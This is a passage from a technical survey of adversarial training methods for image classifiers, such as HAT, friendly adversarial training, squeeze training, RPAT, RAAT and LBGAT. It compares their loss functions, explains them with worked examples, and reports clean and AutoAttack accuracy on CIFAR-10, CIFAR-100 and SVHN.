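$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(\tilde{x}), \tilde{y}\big)$$

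In step 3, the frozen network labels $x + r$, not the helper itself, according to both Yang, Kong and Kim, in their paper on ARoW, and Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*. HAT therefore takes the label predicted for an image within the budget and attaches it to the helper, which is twice as far from $x$.

The usual description of HAT leaves out that a helper can keep its true label. The attack computes $r$ against the network in training, so the frozen network may still classify $x + r$ correctly. When it does, the helper acts as an adversarial example at twice the budget and pushes the boundary outward, the opposite of the helper term's purpose. An ordinary network has almost no robustness to attacks computed against it, but a perturbation made for a different network is usually weaker. How far the helper term limits the margin therefore depends on how often these perturbations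 also change the frozen network's prediction.

With ten attack steps, HAT needs roughly a tenth more computation per training step than TRADES. TRADES needs about twelve forward and backward passes: ten for the attack and two for the clean and adversarial images in the update. HAT adds another for the helper and a forward pass through the frozen network. The frozen network also needs its own training run. Yang, Kong and Kim count this as a practical disadvantage compared with ARoW, which needs no second network.

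### A worked example with one pixel

Consider a one-pixel image of class A with a clean value of 120 on the 0-to-255 scale. The budget is 8, and class B lies at higher values. The attack moves the pixel to 128, and the helper is at 136. If the frozen network classifies 128 as B, the helper is labeled B. HAT then trains the network to predict A at 120, to make the same prediction at 128 as at 120, and to predict B at 136. A boundary anywhere between 128 and 136 satisfies all three.

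To see how the terms balance, let the network's probability for class A fall smoothly around a boundary at $b$, as $1/(1 + e^{(v-b)/2})$ for pixel value $v$. With $\beta = 6$ and, for illustration, $\gamma = 0.5$, the loss is:

| Boundary $b$ | TRADES terms | Helper term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 134 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 136 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 140 | 0.01 | 1.06 | 1.08 |

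A boundary at 129 would already resist every permitted attack, but the TRADES terms keep shrinking as the boundary moves outward, even past 136, because with this smooth function a wider margin makes the network more confident at 120 and 128. Adding the helper term reverses this trend, and the total loss is lowest with the boundary just below 135. If the network could also make its probability change more sharply, it could bring every term close to zero with a boundary anywhere between 128 and 136. If the frozen network had classified 128 as class A, all the terms would shrink as the boundary moved outward.

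For a real image, $r$ has 3,072 components and its direction depends on the current weights. A helper limits the margin only along that direction, and the attack may produce a different one the next time the image is used in training.

### Is the changed label correct?

By human standards, a helper example's changed label is usually wrong. At the normal CIFAR-10 budget, the doubled perturbation changes each pixel value by at most 16/255, about 6% of the range, and a frog altered by that much generally still looks like a frog. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe their helpers as "wrongly labelled examples".

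The distances between images that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured support the same conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 1, a helper lies at most 0.063 from the training image it was made from, while CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are at least 0.212 apart. The helper must therefore be at least 0.149 from every training image of another class. A classifier that copies the class of the nearest training image would give every helper its original label, whereas HAT trains the network to give it a different one.

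The argument for HAT is that the helper labels serve to place the decision boundary, and whether they are correct matters less. Robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't measure behaviour at 16/255. If shrinking each class's region leaves more room for clean images of neighbouring classes, the benefit of the wrong labels can outweigh the harm. The harm should appear when an attacker exceeds the perturbation budget, because the helper term trains the network to change its prediction soon after that limit. A HAT network and a TRADES network with the same accuracy at 8/255 could therefore differ considerably at 12/255 or 16/255, and anyone unsure of the attacker's strength has reason to prefer the network with the wider margin.

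A larger training budget makes the helper's changed label somewhat easier to defend. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-image argument holds up to a budget of about 13.5/255, where the doubled perturbation reaches halfway between the two closest images of different classes. Above that budget, some helpers could lie nearer to the other class, though most pairs of images are further apart than those two. But a budget large enough to make the changed label right in most cases might also make the ordinary adversarial image ambiguous, and TRADES trains the model to keep its original prediction on that image.

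In the code repository for HAT, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that a ResNet-18 trained for a budget of 12/255 reaches a clean accuracy of 79.30% and a robust accuracy of 33.47%, compared with 84.90% and 49.08% at 8/255. Any method loses accuracy when the budget grows, so we can't tell from the drop alone whether the helpers become more or less useful.

### Results with and without extra data

The 49.08% is accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, without extra training data. This is a good result for such a small network. It is more than one percentage point above all four established methods that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained on a ResNet-18, though they used a different training recipe. With extra data and a WideResNet-28-10, HAT reaches 88.16% clean accuracy and 60.97% under AutoAttack.

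For a comparison with TRADES under a common recipe, there are two independent re-runs, both by developers of competing methods. Yang, Kong and Kim trained each network three times. They used a WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-18 for SVHN and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing:

| Data set | Clean, TRADES | Clean, HAT | AutoAttack, TRADES | AutoAttack, HAT |
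|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.86% | 86.98% | 54.31% | 54.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.23% | 60.42% | 29.07% | 29.42% |
| SVHN | 91.62% | 91.72% | 51.06% | 51.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.92% | 92.10% | 88.19% | 87.93% |

On CIFAR-10, HAT's results roughly match Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's claim, with clean accuracy about a point higher and no loss of robustness. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy falls by 1.8 points, although HAT should raise it. With a hundred classes, the frozen network can assign many more wrong labels, which might make the helper labels noisier, but the experiment doesn't test this.

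The table also shows no sign of gradient masking in HAT. On CIFAR-10, HAT's accuracy is 2.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD, compared with a drop of 2.5 points for TRADES.

Yang, Kong and Kim also broke the CIFAR-10 results down by class. HAT raised average clean accuracy by a percentage point, but on the worst class it lowered clean accuracy from 67.1% to 65.4% and accuracy under 10-step PGD from 27.1% to 24.2%. HAT's gains therefore went to classes the network already handled better, which is a drawback if the difficult class matters. ARoW did better than HAT on both measures and gave the better trade-off throughout as the penalty weight varied.

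Liang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and got results less favourable to HAT. Its clean accuracy was 85.95%, 4.4 points above TRADES, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.28%, compared with 48.33% for TRADES and 47.67% for PGD-AT. On SVHN, HAT was 2.4 points behind TRADES under AutoAttack, whereas Yang, Kong and Kim found it slightly ahead.

So HAT didn't preserve robustness completely in the re-run by Liang and colleagues, but it lost less robustness for its gain in clean accuracy than a smaller TRADES weight would have. In the original weight sweep on a ResNet-18, lowering the weight from $\beta = 5$ to gain 4.4 points of clean accuracy reduces accuracy under 20-step PGD by about four points. In the re-run, HAT scored 0.4 points below TRADES under 20-step PGD and 1.1 points below it under AutoAttack. The training recipes differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest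 that the helper term does more than select a different point on the TRADES trade-off curve.

Differences between implementations are as large as the effects in dispute. Liang and colleagues' HAT network is 1.8 points less robust than the one in the repository, but its clean accuracy is one point higher. Different loss weights could explain these differences.

Extra data makes HAT's case stronger. Yang, Kong and Kim compared it with a method by Rebuffi and colleagues that combines TRADES with extra images, weight averaging and a smoother activation function. Robust accuracy here is under AutoAttack:

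| Network and extra images | Rebuffi and colleagues | HAT |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, 500,000 photographs | 90.47% clean, 60.57% robust | 91.50% clean, 60.96% robust |
| ResNet-18, 500,000 photographs | 87.67% clean, 56.24% robust | 88.98% clean, 56.40% robust |
| ResNet-18, one million generated images | 83.46% clean, 54.22% robust | 86.09% clean, 55.44% robust |

HAT has higher clean and robust accuracy in all three rows, with the larger gain in clean accuracy each time. Its lead is largest with generated images. This fits the idea that the boundary was in the wrong place, since a method that only reduced overfitting should lose most of its advantage when data is plentiful.

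The excess margin may not have caused the gain in clean accuracy, because the helper's label also carries information from a frozen network with high clean accuracy, which can help in other ways. To separate the two effects, one could keep the helper images but label each with the wrong class to which the network in training assigns the highest probability. If clean accuracy rose just as much, information from the frozen network would not be the reason.

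Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the helper term for a different task, detecting images that belong to none of the training classes, such as a handwritten digit given to a network trained on animals and vehicles. An attacker can disguise such an image as a familiar one or make a familiar image look foreign. Their method, HALO, combines TRADES-style penalties against both attacks with HAT's helper term. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random foreign image higher than a random familiar one, scaled to 100. HALO beat the next best method by 3.15 points on average on clean images and by 7.07 under attack. Those gains are for the whole method, though they also report that the helper term appreciably improved performance.

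### Cheaper helpers from the attack itself

*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) applies helpers to robust overfitting. Some researchers attribute this overfitting to training images with a large loss, others to those with a small loss. Remedies include early stopping, temporal ensembling (which trains the network towards an average of its own earlier predictions) and perturbing the network's weights on small-loss images. Hameed and Buesser point out that these remedies reduce clean accuracy more than standard adversarial training does.

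Hameed and Buesser examine whether existing remedies for overfitting complement one another, and add helper examples that they obtain with little extra computation while generating the ordinary adversarial ones. This is possible in principle because a PGD run produces a series of intermediate images before the final one, and the network has to process each of them anyway. They report that the helpers raise clean accuracy when added to the existing remedies. Helpers should be most useful in this setting, because the remedies have already dealt with overfitting but lower clean accuracy, which is the remaining problem.

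### Moderate margins without changed labels

Liang and colleagues accept the diagnosis of excess margin but avoid wrong labels. Their moderate-margin adversarial training, or MMAT, gives each image its own perturbation budget:

1. Train a "strategy" network with PGD-AT at 8/255.
2. Estimate each training image's margin with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps towards its nearest part.
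3. Leave images that the strategy network misclassifies unperturbed.
4. Sort the rest by margin. The 40% nearest the boundary share a budget equal to the largest margin in their group, the next 30% get their group's average margin, and the last 30% get the smallest margin in theirs.

On CIFAR-10 this gives 5/255, 10/255 and 15/255. To save computation, Liang and colleagues sort images by the network's largest logit, which rises with the margin, instead of measuring the margin itself. An image goes into the lowest group if that logit is at most 2 and into the highest if it is above 6.

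MMAT's choice of budgets is less cautious than it sounds, because it reduces crossings among vulnerable images without removing them and trains easy images at almost twice the usual budget. The lowest group's budget is the largest margin in the group, so an attack on the strategy network could still push nearly all of the group's images over the boundary. The highest group's budget is the smallest margin in that group, so the attack could push none of its images over.

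The loss also differs from that of TRADES. MMAT uses the PGD-AT loss plus MART's margin term on the perturbed image, and the squared distance between the network's logits and a teacher's on the clean image. The teacher has the same architecture and is trained with PGD-AT at the milder budget of 6/255. Clean and robust accuracy were both high when the teacher term had a weight of 1/4 or 1/8. A weight of 1 raised clean accuracy further but lowered robust accuracy.

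In the comparison on a ResNet-18, where Liang and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its robust accuracy on the test set, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 83.50% | 52.69% | 47.67% |
| TRADES | 81.57% | 52.90% | 48.33% |
| HAT | 85.95% | 52.49% | 47.28% |
| MMAT | 85.32% | 55.58% | 48.49% |

MMAT leads TRADES by 2.7 points under PGD but by only 0.2 under AutoAttack. MART's accuracy fell by a similar amount between the two attacks in the same experiment, so the margin term that MMAT and MART share is a likely reason for the drop. MMAT's gain in clean accuracy is more convincing, at 3.8 points over TRADES with no loss under AutoAttack. On SVHN, MMAT had the highest clean accuracy, 93.45%, but was 1.3 points less robust than TRADES under AutoAttack.

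Moving the limits of the groups changes the trade-off much more than changing the budget of the vulnerable images. When Liang and colleagues raised the logit limit of the lowest group from 2 to 4, which gave more images the small budget, clean accuracy rose from 85.3% to 87.7% and accuracy under PGD fell from 55.6% to 52.1%. They also say a smaller budget for this group appears to favour clean accuracy, which their figures partly support. Reducing the budget from 7/255 to 5/255 raised clean accuracy from 84.77% to 85.32%, but reducing it further to 3/255 lowered clean accuracy slightly, to 85.15%. Accuracy under PGD fell a little at both steps.

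MMAT leaves misclassified images unperturbed, which seems to contradict the experiment behind MART, in which Wang, Zou and colleagues found that doing so sharply reduced robust accuracy. Within MMAT, however, Liang and colleagues found that ranking and attacking all images, misclassified ones included, lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Robustness also fell when they attacked only the correctly classified images but gave them all the same perturbation budget. The larger budgets for easy images may therefore make up for not attacking hard ones. If so, skipping misclassified images would be safe only in combination with the rest of MMAT.

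## Weaker, reversed and interpolated perturbations as extra training inputs

HAT perturbs an image further than the budget allows and usually changes its label. Other researchers keep the original label and stop the attack early, reverse it so that the image becomes easier to classify, or blend several versions of the image into one input.

### Stopping the attack early

PGD takes a fixed number of steps, even if the first few already fool the network. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the remaining steps do harm because they can carry an image deep into a region that contains clean images of another class. The network then has to separate classes whose inputs are mixed together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues call this cross-over mixture. To look for it, they trained an eight-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes and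 projected its seventh-layer outputs onto two dimensions. The classes were clearly separate for clean images, heavily mixed for 20-step PGD examples, and much less mixed when the attack stopped as soon as it succeeded.

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) therefore looks for the perturbation with the lowest loss among those that fool the network by a margin $\rho$:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f(x'), y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \ell(f(x'), y) - \min_k \ell(f(x'), k) \ge \rho$$

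With cross-entropy, the condition means the network gives its predicted class at least $e^\rho$ times the probability of the correct one. In practice, Zhang, Xu and colleagues run PGD until the network misclassifies the image and then take $\tau$ more steps, with $\tau$ between 0 and 3. If the attack never succeeds, PGD runs for its full number of steps.

In the one-pixel example, the image of class A has a clean value of 120 and a budget of 8. If the boundary is currently at 123, PGD with steps of 2 passes through 122, 124 and 126 and ends at 128, while FAT with $\tau = 0$ stops at 124. Training on that point might move the boundary to 125, and the next attack would then stop at 126. Repeating this can move the boundary past 128, but if there are clean images of class B at 126, training on them will oppose these small shifts. PGD-AT would train the network from the start to assign 128, a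 point beyond those images, to class A.

Stopping the attack early also saves computation, but the saving shrinks during training because the attack needs more steps as the network becomes more robust. In experiments with a small network and a ResNet-18, raising $\tau$ above 2 kept lowering clean accuracy but no longer improved robust accuracy.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also applied early stopping to TRADES with $\beta = 6$. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, they compared their results with the published TRADES figures:

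| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| FAT for TRADES, budget 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| FAT for TRADES, budget 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

At the usual budget, FAT gains 1.7 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.6 points under PGD. A smaller TRADES weight has a similar effect. In the original weight sweep on a ResNet-18, reducing $\beta$ from 5 to 3 raised clean accuracy by 2.1 points and lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.9 points. Doubling the training budget gives a small gain under PGD but none under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

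Without the TRADES penalty, FAT reached 89.3% clean accuracy and 46.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD on a WideResNet-32-10. Its clean accuracy was two points higher than that of the original PGD-AT network. Its robust accuracy was about the same as that network's, but well below the 57.7% that Rice and colleagues got by stopping PGD-AT early. FAT's clean accuracy was still about six points below what Mądry and colleagues got from ordinary training, although Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that robustness need not compromise clean accuracy.

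When Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PGD-AT at perturbation budgets above about 15/255, its robust accuracy dropped sharply. FAT continued to work at larger budgets, as one would expect if cross-over mixture causes the failure.

### Perturbations that lower the loss

Changing one sign in PGD turns the attack into help for the network:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

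Reversing an adversarial perturbation produces an image that looks almost the same as the original but is easier for the network to classify. Li and colleagues call this a collaborative example, and Dong and colleagues call it an inverse adversarial example. Others call it an anti-adversary and mix such inputs with ordinary adversarial examples to make accuracy more even across classes.

On an ordinary ResNet-18, Li and colleagues reduced the average loss on CIFAR-10 test images from about 0.2 to almost zero with 100 such steps. This was harder on adversarially trained networks, whose loss changes less around each image. They then trained a ResNet-18 with the clean loss and a KL penalty between its predictions on the clean image and the collaborative one. Its accuracy under PGD was well above the near-zero level of ordinary training, even though it had never trained on an adversarial example.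 Flattening the loss in directions that lower it evidently also flattens it somewhat in directions that raise it. But the network was far less robust than one trained with TRADES, and it overfitted more severely.

Their main method, squeeze training, flattens both sides together:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{x',\,x''} D\big(p(x'),\, p(x'')\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad p_y(x') \ge p_y(x) \ge p_y(x'')$$

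Here $x'$ is the collaborative example, $x''$ is the adversarial one, both lie within the budget, and $D$ is a symmetric measure such as the squared distance. The search works as follows:

1. Start both examples at the clean image plus a little noise.
2. Compare the losses of the clean image and the two examples. Continue the adversarial search from the input with the highest loss and the collaborative search from the input with the lowest.
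3. Move both inputs in the direction that increases the difference between their predictions, and project them back into the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then update the weights on the loss above.

Without the ordering constraint, the search could return two adversarial examples that fool the network in different ways, and making the network's predictions on them agree would serve little purpose.

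The TRADES penalty pulls on the clean prediction. Squeeze training generally compares two perturbed images, so its penalty pulls on the collaborative prediction instead. The clean prediction still changes, because the same network weights process all three images. The search also takes about twice as much computation as the TRADES attack, since it perturbs two inputs at each step. Li and colleagues, whose evaluation includes AutoAttack, report robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than one point higher than that of the best earlier methods without extra data.

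Dong and colleagues use the reversed perturbation to fix the unreliable target in TRADES. Their loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\check{x})\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

where $x'$ is the PGD example and $\check{x}$ the inverse one. Suppose the true class is 1, the clean prediction is $(0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$ and the perturbed one is $(0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$. Matching the clean prediction would raise the probability of class 1 only to 0.2. If the reversed perturbation changes the clean prediction to $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, the target becomes 0.6 and the network's most likely class is now the right one.

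But the target must not become too confident. If $p(\check{x})$ reached $(1, 0, 0)$, the KL term would equal the cross-entropy, and the whole loss would be $1 + \lambda$ times that of PGD-AT. Dong and colleagues guard against this by adding a term to the reversed attack that keeps the network's internal representation of $\check{x}$ close to that of the clean image and away from that of the adversarial one.

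Running a second attack for every image would nearly double the computation needed to generate examples. Dong and colleagues therefore keep a single inverse perturbation for each class, add it to every image of that class, and update it by one gradient step per batch. The shared perturbation averages out peculiarities of individual images, and they also intend it to reduce imbalance between classes. From a chosen epoch on, they average the resulting predictions over epochs to make the targets more stable. They report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They also report that the method improves single-step adversarial training with little extra computation.

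### Points between the clean and the perturbed image

In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) argue that adversarial training already makes the network too insensitive to perturbations of vulnerable images. They measured the mean squared difference between the network's logits for the clean and perturbed versions of each test image. For an ordinary ResNet-18 under random noise, the difference was larger on images that the network then misclassified, but for a PGD-AT network under 20-step PGD, it was smaller on images where the attack succeeded. They found similar patterns on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

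They conclude that the network has learned these failure cases "better" than the others and that the remaining problem is a boundary too close to them. A simpler explanation for the measurement is that images near the boundary can cross it with only a small change in their logits, so a small change doesn't show that the network has learned them well. Suppose an attack changes one image's logits from $(10, 2)$ to $(6, 4)$ and another's from $(3, 2.5)$ to $(2.5, 3)$. The mean squared change is 10 for the first image, which the network still classifies correctly, and only 0.25 for the second, which it now gets wrong.

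Their remedy, robust perception adversarial training (RPAT), adds a point $\tilde{x} = x + \alpha(x' - x)$ on the line between the clean image and the adversarial one. With $z$ for the logits, the loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\left(\frac{z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)}{\alpha},\; \frac{z(x') - z(\tilde{x})}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. At the default $\alpha = 0.5$, the second term is zero when the logits at the midpoint are the average of those at the two ends. If the logit for the correct class falls from 5 to 3 along the line, its midpoint value should be 4. A value of 4.8 would mean slow change in the first half and fast change in the second, and this logit would contribute $(-0.4 + 3.6)^2 = 10.24$ before averaging.

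The penalty makes the logits change at a constant rate between the two images but doesn't require the rate to be low, so the cross-entropy term must still keep the decision boundary away from the images. Wang and Liu derive a bound on how fast the network's output can change, but it includes the slope at the clean image, which the penalty doesn't control. In their tests, replacing the squared error with KL divergence or cosine similarity made little difference, as did using representations from earlier layers instead of the logits.

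### Two augmented copies and their blends

Networks usually train on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each image. Tack and colleagues (2022) used these copies in consistency adversarial training, or Cons-AT. As Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, describe it, Cons-AT attacks two augmented copies of one image and adds a penalty for differences between the predictions on the two results:

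$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p(\dot{x}')\,\|\,p(\ddot{x}')\big)$$

The dots mark the two copies. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint. The idea is that cropping or mirroring an image should not change the class an attack most easily confuses it with. For example, if an attack makes the model classify a frog as a bird, it should not make the model classify the mirrored image as a truck.

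Another approach blends different images. Interpolation consistency training, a method for unlabelled data, trains the network so that its prediction on a blend of two images matches the same blend of its predictions on each image. Interpolated adversarial training applies this blending to both clean and adversarial images and mixes their labels in the same proportions.

Wang, Ye and colleagues combine the two approaches in a term called DICAR (domain interpolation consistency adversarial regularization), which blends two perturbed copies of the same image:

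$$\mathrm{JS}\Big(p\big(\mu\dot{x}' + (1-\mu)\ddot{x}'\big)\;\Big\|\;\mu\,p(\dot{x}) + (1-\mu)\,p(\ddot{x})\Big)$$

They draw the proportion $\mu$ at random. Suppose it is 0.5 and the network predicts $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ for an image and $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$ for its mirror image, so the target is $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. If the network predicts $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$ for the blend of the two perturbed copies, the penalty is 0.023, whereas the KL divergence from the target to that prediction would be 0.090. Even at its usual weight of 1, the penalty is small compared with a cross-entropy of around 0.9.

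Like RPAT, DICAR aims to make the network's internal representations change in proportion to the perturbation as long as the predicted class stays the same. Wang, Ye and colleagues prove that DICAR penalises the network's second and higher derivatives, so it does not penalise linear changes. But their proof lets the perturbation budget shrink to zero, which removes the attack and leaves only the difference between the two augmented copies in the formula. The theorem therefore has little bearing on perturbations of 8/255.

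### How much to perturb images near the boundary

Wang, Ye and colleagues also tested whether images near the boundary need strong perturbations at all. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with PGD-AT, except that images the network misclassified stayed unperturbed. They defined a boundary sample as an image that the network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the budget, 0.8/255, can still push into another class. Then they repeated the training with the perturbation for one group reduced to either 0.8/255 or zero:

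| Group with reduced perturbations | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary samples | Almost no change | Changes with the strength, and improves at a suitable one |
| Other correctly classified images | Falls severely | Not the focus of the comparison |

Wang, Ye and colleagues show these outcomes as training curves. They infer that perturbing boundary samples at full strength complicates the decision boundary without making the network more robust.

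The groups probably differ greatly in size, which makes the contrast less surprising. On their ordinary PGD-AT ResNet-18, 10-step PGD at the full budget lowers test accuracy by 31 points. If accuracy fell evenly as the budget grew, a tenth of the budget would lower it by about three points. The boundary group would then be a few percent of the images, and reducing perturbations for all the others would come close to ordinary training. In the experiment behind MART, by contrast, Wang, Zou and colleagues compared groups of equal size. The misclassified images that mattered most in that experiment were unperturbed in every run here, including the baseline.

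The clean-accuracy result is more informative because it suggests that the treatment of a small group affects predictions on other images. It supports MMA, which adapts the perturbation to each image's margin, and other methods that reduce the pressure near the boundary, as HAT aims to do. It is evidence against giving extra weight to the images closest to the boundary, as GAIRAT does. If perturbing those images contributes almost nothing to robustness, emphasising them can reduce clean accuracy with little gain in robustness.

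This doesn't settle the whole disagreement, because Wang, Ye and colleagues only reduced perturbations and didn't increase them or their weights. GAIRAT and ARoW also emphasise many images that withstand a tenth of the perturbation budget but not all of it, and in this experiment those images belong to the group that needs full perturbations. A method could therefore use smaller perturbations on the closest images and still give more weight to the moderately vulnerable ones.

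Robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT) applies this finding. It trains on the ordinary PGD example unless an attack with a tenth of the budget already succeeds, in which case it trains on that weaker example. It adds DICAR for images that the network classifies correctly when clean. A variant, RAAT++, also uses MART's loss terms. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, the weaker perturbations and DICAR each improved both clean and robust accuracy. A training step takes considerably more computation than in PGD-AT because RAAT also runs the weak attack and attacks two augmented copies.

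### Results under AutoAttack

Both papers use the same ResNet-18 baselines, with identical clean and AutoAttack figures, so it is possible to compare their methods directly. All results are averages of three runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.92% | 46.74% | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 55.39% | 24.51% |
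| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% | 49.83% | 25.00% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 58.53% | 25.39% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 58.53% | 25.65% |
| RAAT++ | 79.70% | 47.50% | 53.12% | 25.32% |
| PGD-AT + RPAT | 83.20% | 48.00% | 58.22% | 24.88% |
| TRADES + RPAT | 80.02% | 47.47% | 57.50% | 25.05% |
| MART + RPAT | 75.44% | 47.03% | 50.72% | 25.34% |
| Cons-AT + RPAT | 84.12% | 48.98% | 60.33% | 26.31% |

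On CIFAR-10, RAAT improves on PGD-AT by 0.8 points in clean accuracy and 1.2 points under AutoAttack. It beats Cons-AT by only 0.3 and 0.2 points, about as much as results vary between runs. Cons-AT with RPAT beats RAAT on both measures and both data sets, although Wang, Ye and colleagues don't include this combination in their comparison. RPAT works less well with other losses. On CIFAR-10, it slightly lowers the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES, and it lowers the clean accuracy of MART by 2.5 points.

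RAAT's lead over PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 falls from 3.2 points under 100-step PGD to 1.2 under AutoAttack, so part of its apparent robustness disappears under the stronger test. RPAT's lead over PGD-AT grows from 0.7 points under 20-step PGD to 1.3 under AutoAttack. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, RAAT reaches 51.76% under AutoAttack, 0.8 points above PGD-AT, and its clean accuracy of 87.54% is almost the same as PGD-AT's.

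Both papers also add their terms to ReBAT, a method against robust overfitting that averages the network's weights during training. These results are for PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18:

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% | 57.26% | 25.83% |
| ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% | 56.13% | 27.60% |
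| ReBAT + RPAT | 82.63% | 51.00% | 56.84% | 27.68% |
| ReBAT + RAAT | 82.76% | 51.65% | 56.92% | 28.08% |

The RPAT row uses the figures from Wang and Liu. Wang, Ye and colleagues report lower figures for RPAT on CIFAR-10, 82.27% and 50.75%. With those, RAAT's lead over RPAT under AutoAttack is 0.9 points instead of 0.65. RAAT improves on ReBAT by less than a point on each measure.

Wang and Liu also tried a larger training budget of 10/255 after the first cut in the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AutoAttack accuracy of ReBAT with RPAT by 0.25 points but lowered its clean accuracy by 3.4 points. On a WideResNet-34-10 at the usual budget, adding RPAT to ReBAT raised clean accuracy from 85.25% to 86.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 54.78% to 54.97%. PGD-AT with weight averaging reached 87.66% clean accuracy on that network but only 52.65% under AutoAttack.

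## Targets taken from other networks and from soft labels

Squeeze training, RPAT and DICAR add new inputs to adversarial training. Other methods keep the ordinary adversarial example but change its target. They replace or supplement the one-hot label with another network's output, a softened label or something that isn't a label.

### Why a one-hot label may be the wrong target

A human would nearly always still consider the original label correct after a perturbation of 8/255. The objection to using this label as a target is that it trains a robust network to be more confident than is warranted. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) argue in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* that the label describes the clean image, while the attack has moved the input towards other classes.

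Wu and colleagues compared an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with an ordinary one on CIFAR-10. The robust network was less confident overall and least confident on images it got wrong, and its predictions changed little under a 10-step PGD attack. They conclude that an image and all its permitted perturbations should share one soft target. But the robust network had learned this behaviour from one-hot labels, so the comparison alone doesn't show that softer targets would improve it.

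A better reason is the target's effect on the weight update. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the prediction minus the target. Suppose the network predicts $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ for a perturbed image of class 1. With a one-hot label, the gradient for the first logit is $-0.4$ and reaches zero only when the network is certain. With a target of $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, it is $-0.1$ and reaches zero at a probability of 0.7. If the network could become certain only by memorising the image, the gradient from the softer target would no longer push it to do so.

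Many methods adjust the softness by dividing the logits by a temperature $\tau$ before converting them to probabilities. Logits of $(2, 1, 0)$ give $(0.67, 0.24, 0.09)$ at $\tau = 1$ and $(0.51, 0.31, 0.19)$ at $\tau = 2$.

### Clean teachers

*Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2020) takes the robust network's target from a second network that trains only on clean images. The clean network might misclassify a dog as a cat, which is understandable, whereas an attack can make a robust network misclassify the dog as a truck. Matching the clean network should teach the robust network which classes are similar.

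In the simpler version of the method, BGAT, they train the clean network first and freeze it. In LBGAT, the full method, both networks train together on the loss

$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(z_R(x'),\, z_C(x)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(p_C(x),\, y\big)$$

where $R$ is the robust network, $C$ the clean one and $z$ the logits. The squared error changes both networks, so the clean network moves towards logits that the robust one can reproduce, while the cross-entropy keeps it accurate. The robust network has no labelled loss of its own. When Cui and colleagues added one, accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.6% to 55.5%.

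A larger teacher cannot explain the results, because the clean network was a ResNet-18 and the robust one a much larger WideResNet-34-10. Longer training cannot either, since Cui and colleagues followed the 100-epoch schedule of TRADES. Robust accuracy here is under AutoAttack:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 84.92% | 52.64% | 56.50% | 26.87% |
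| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.86% | 70.03% | 27.05% |
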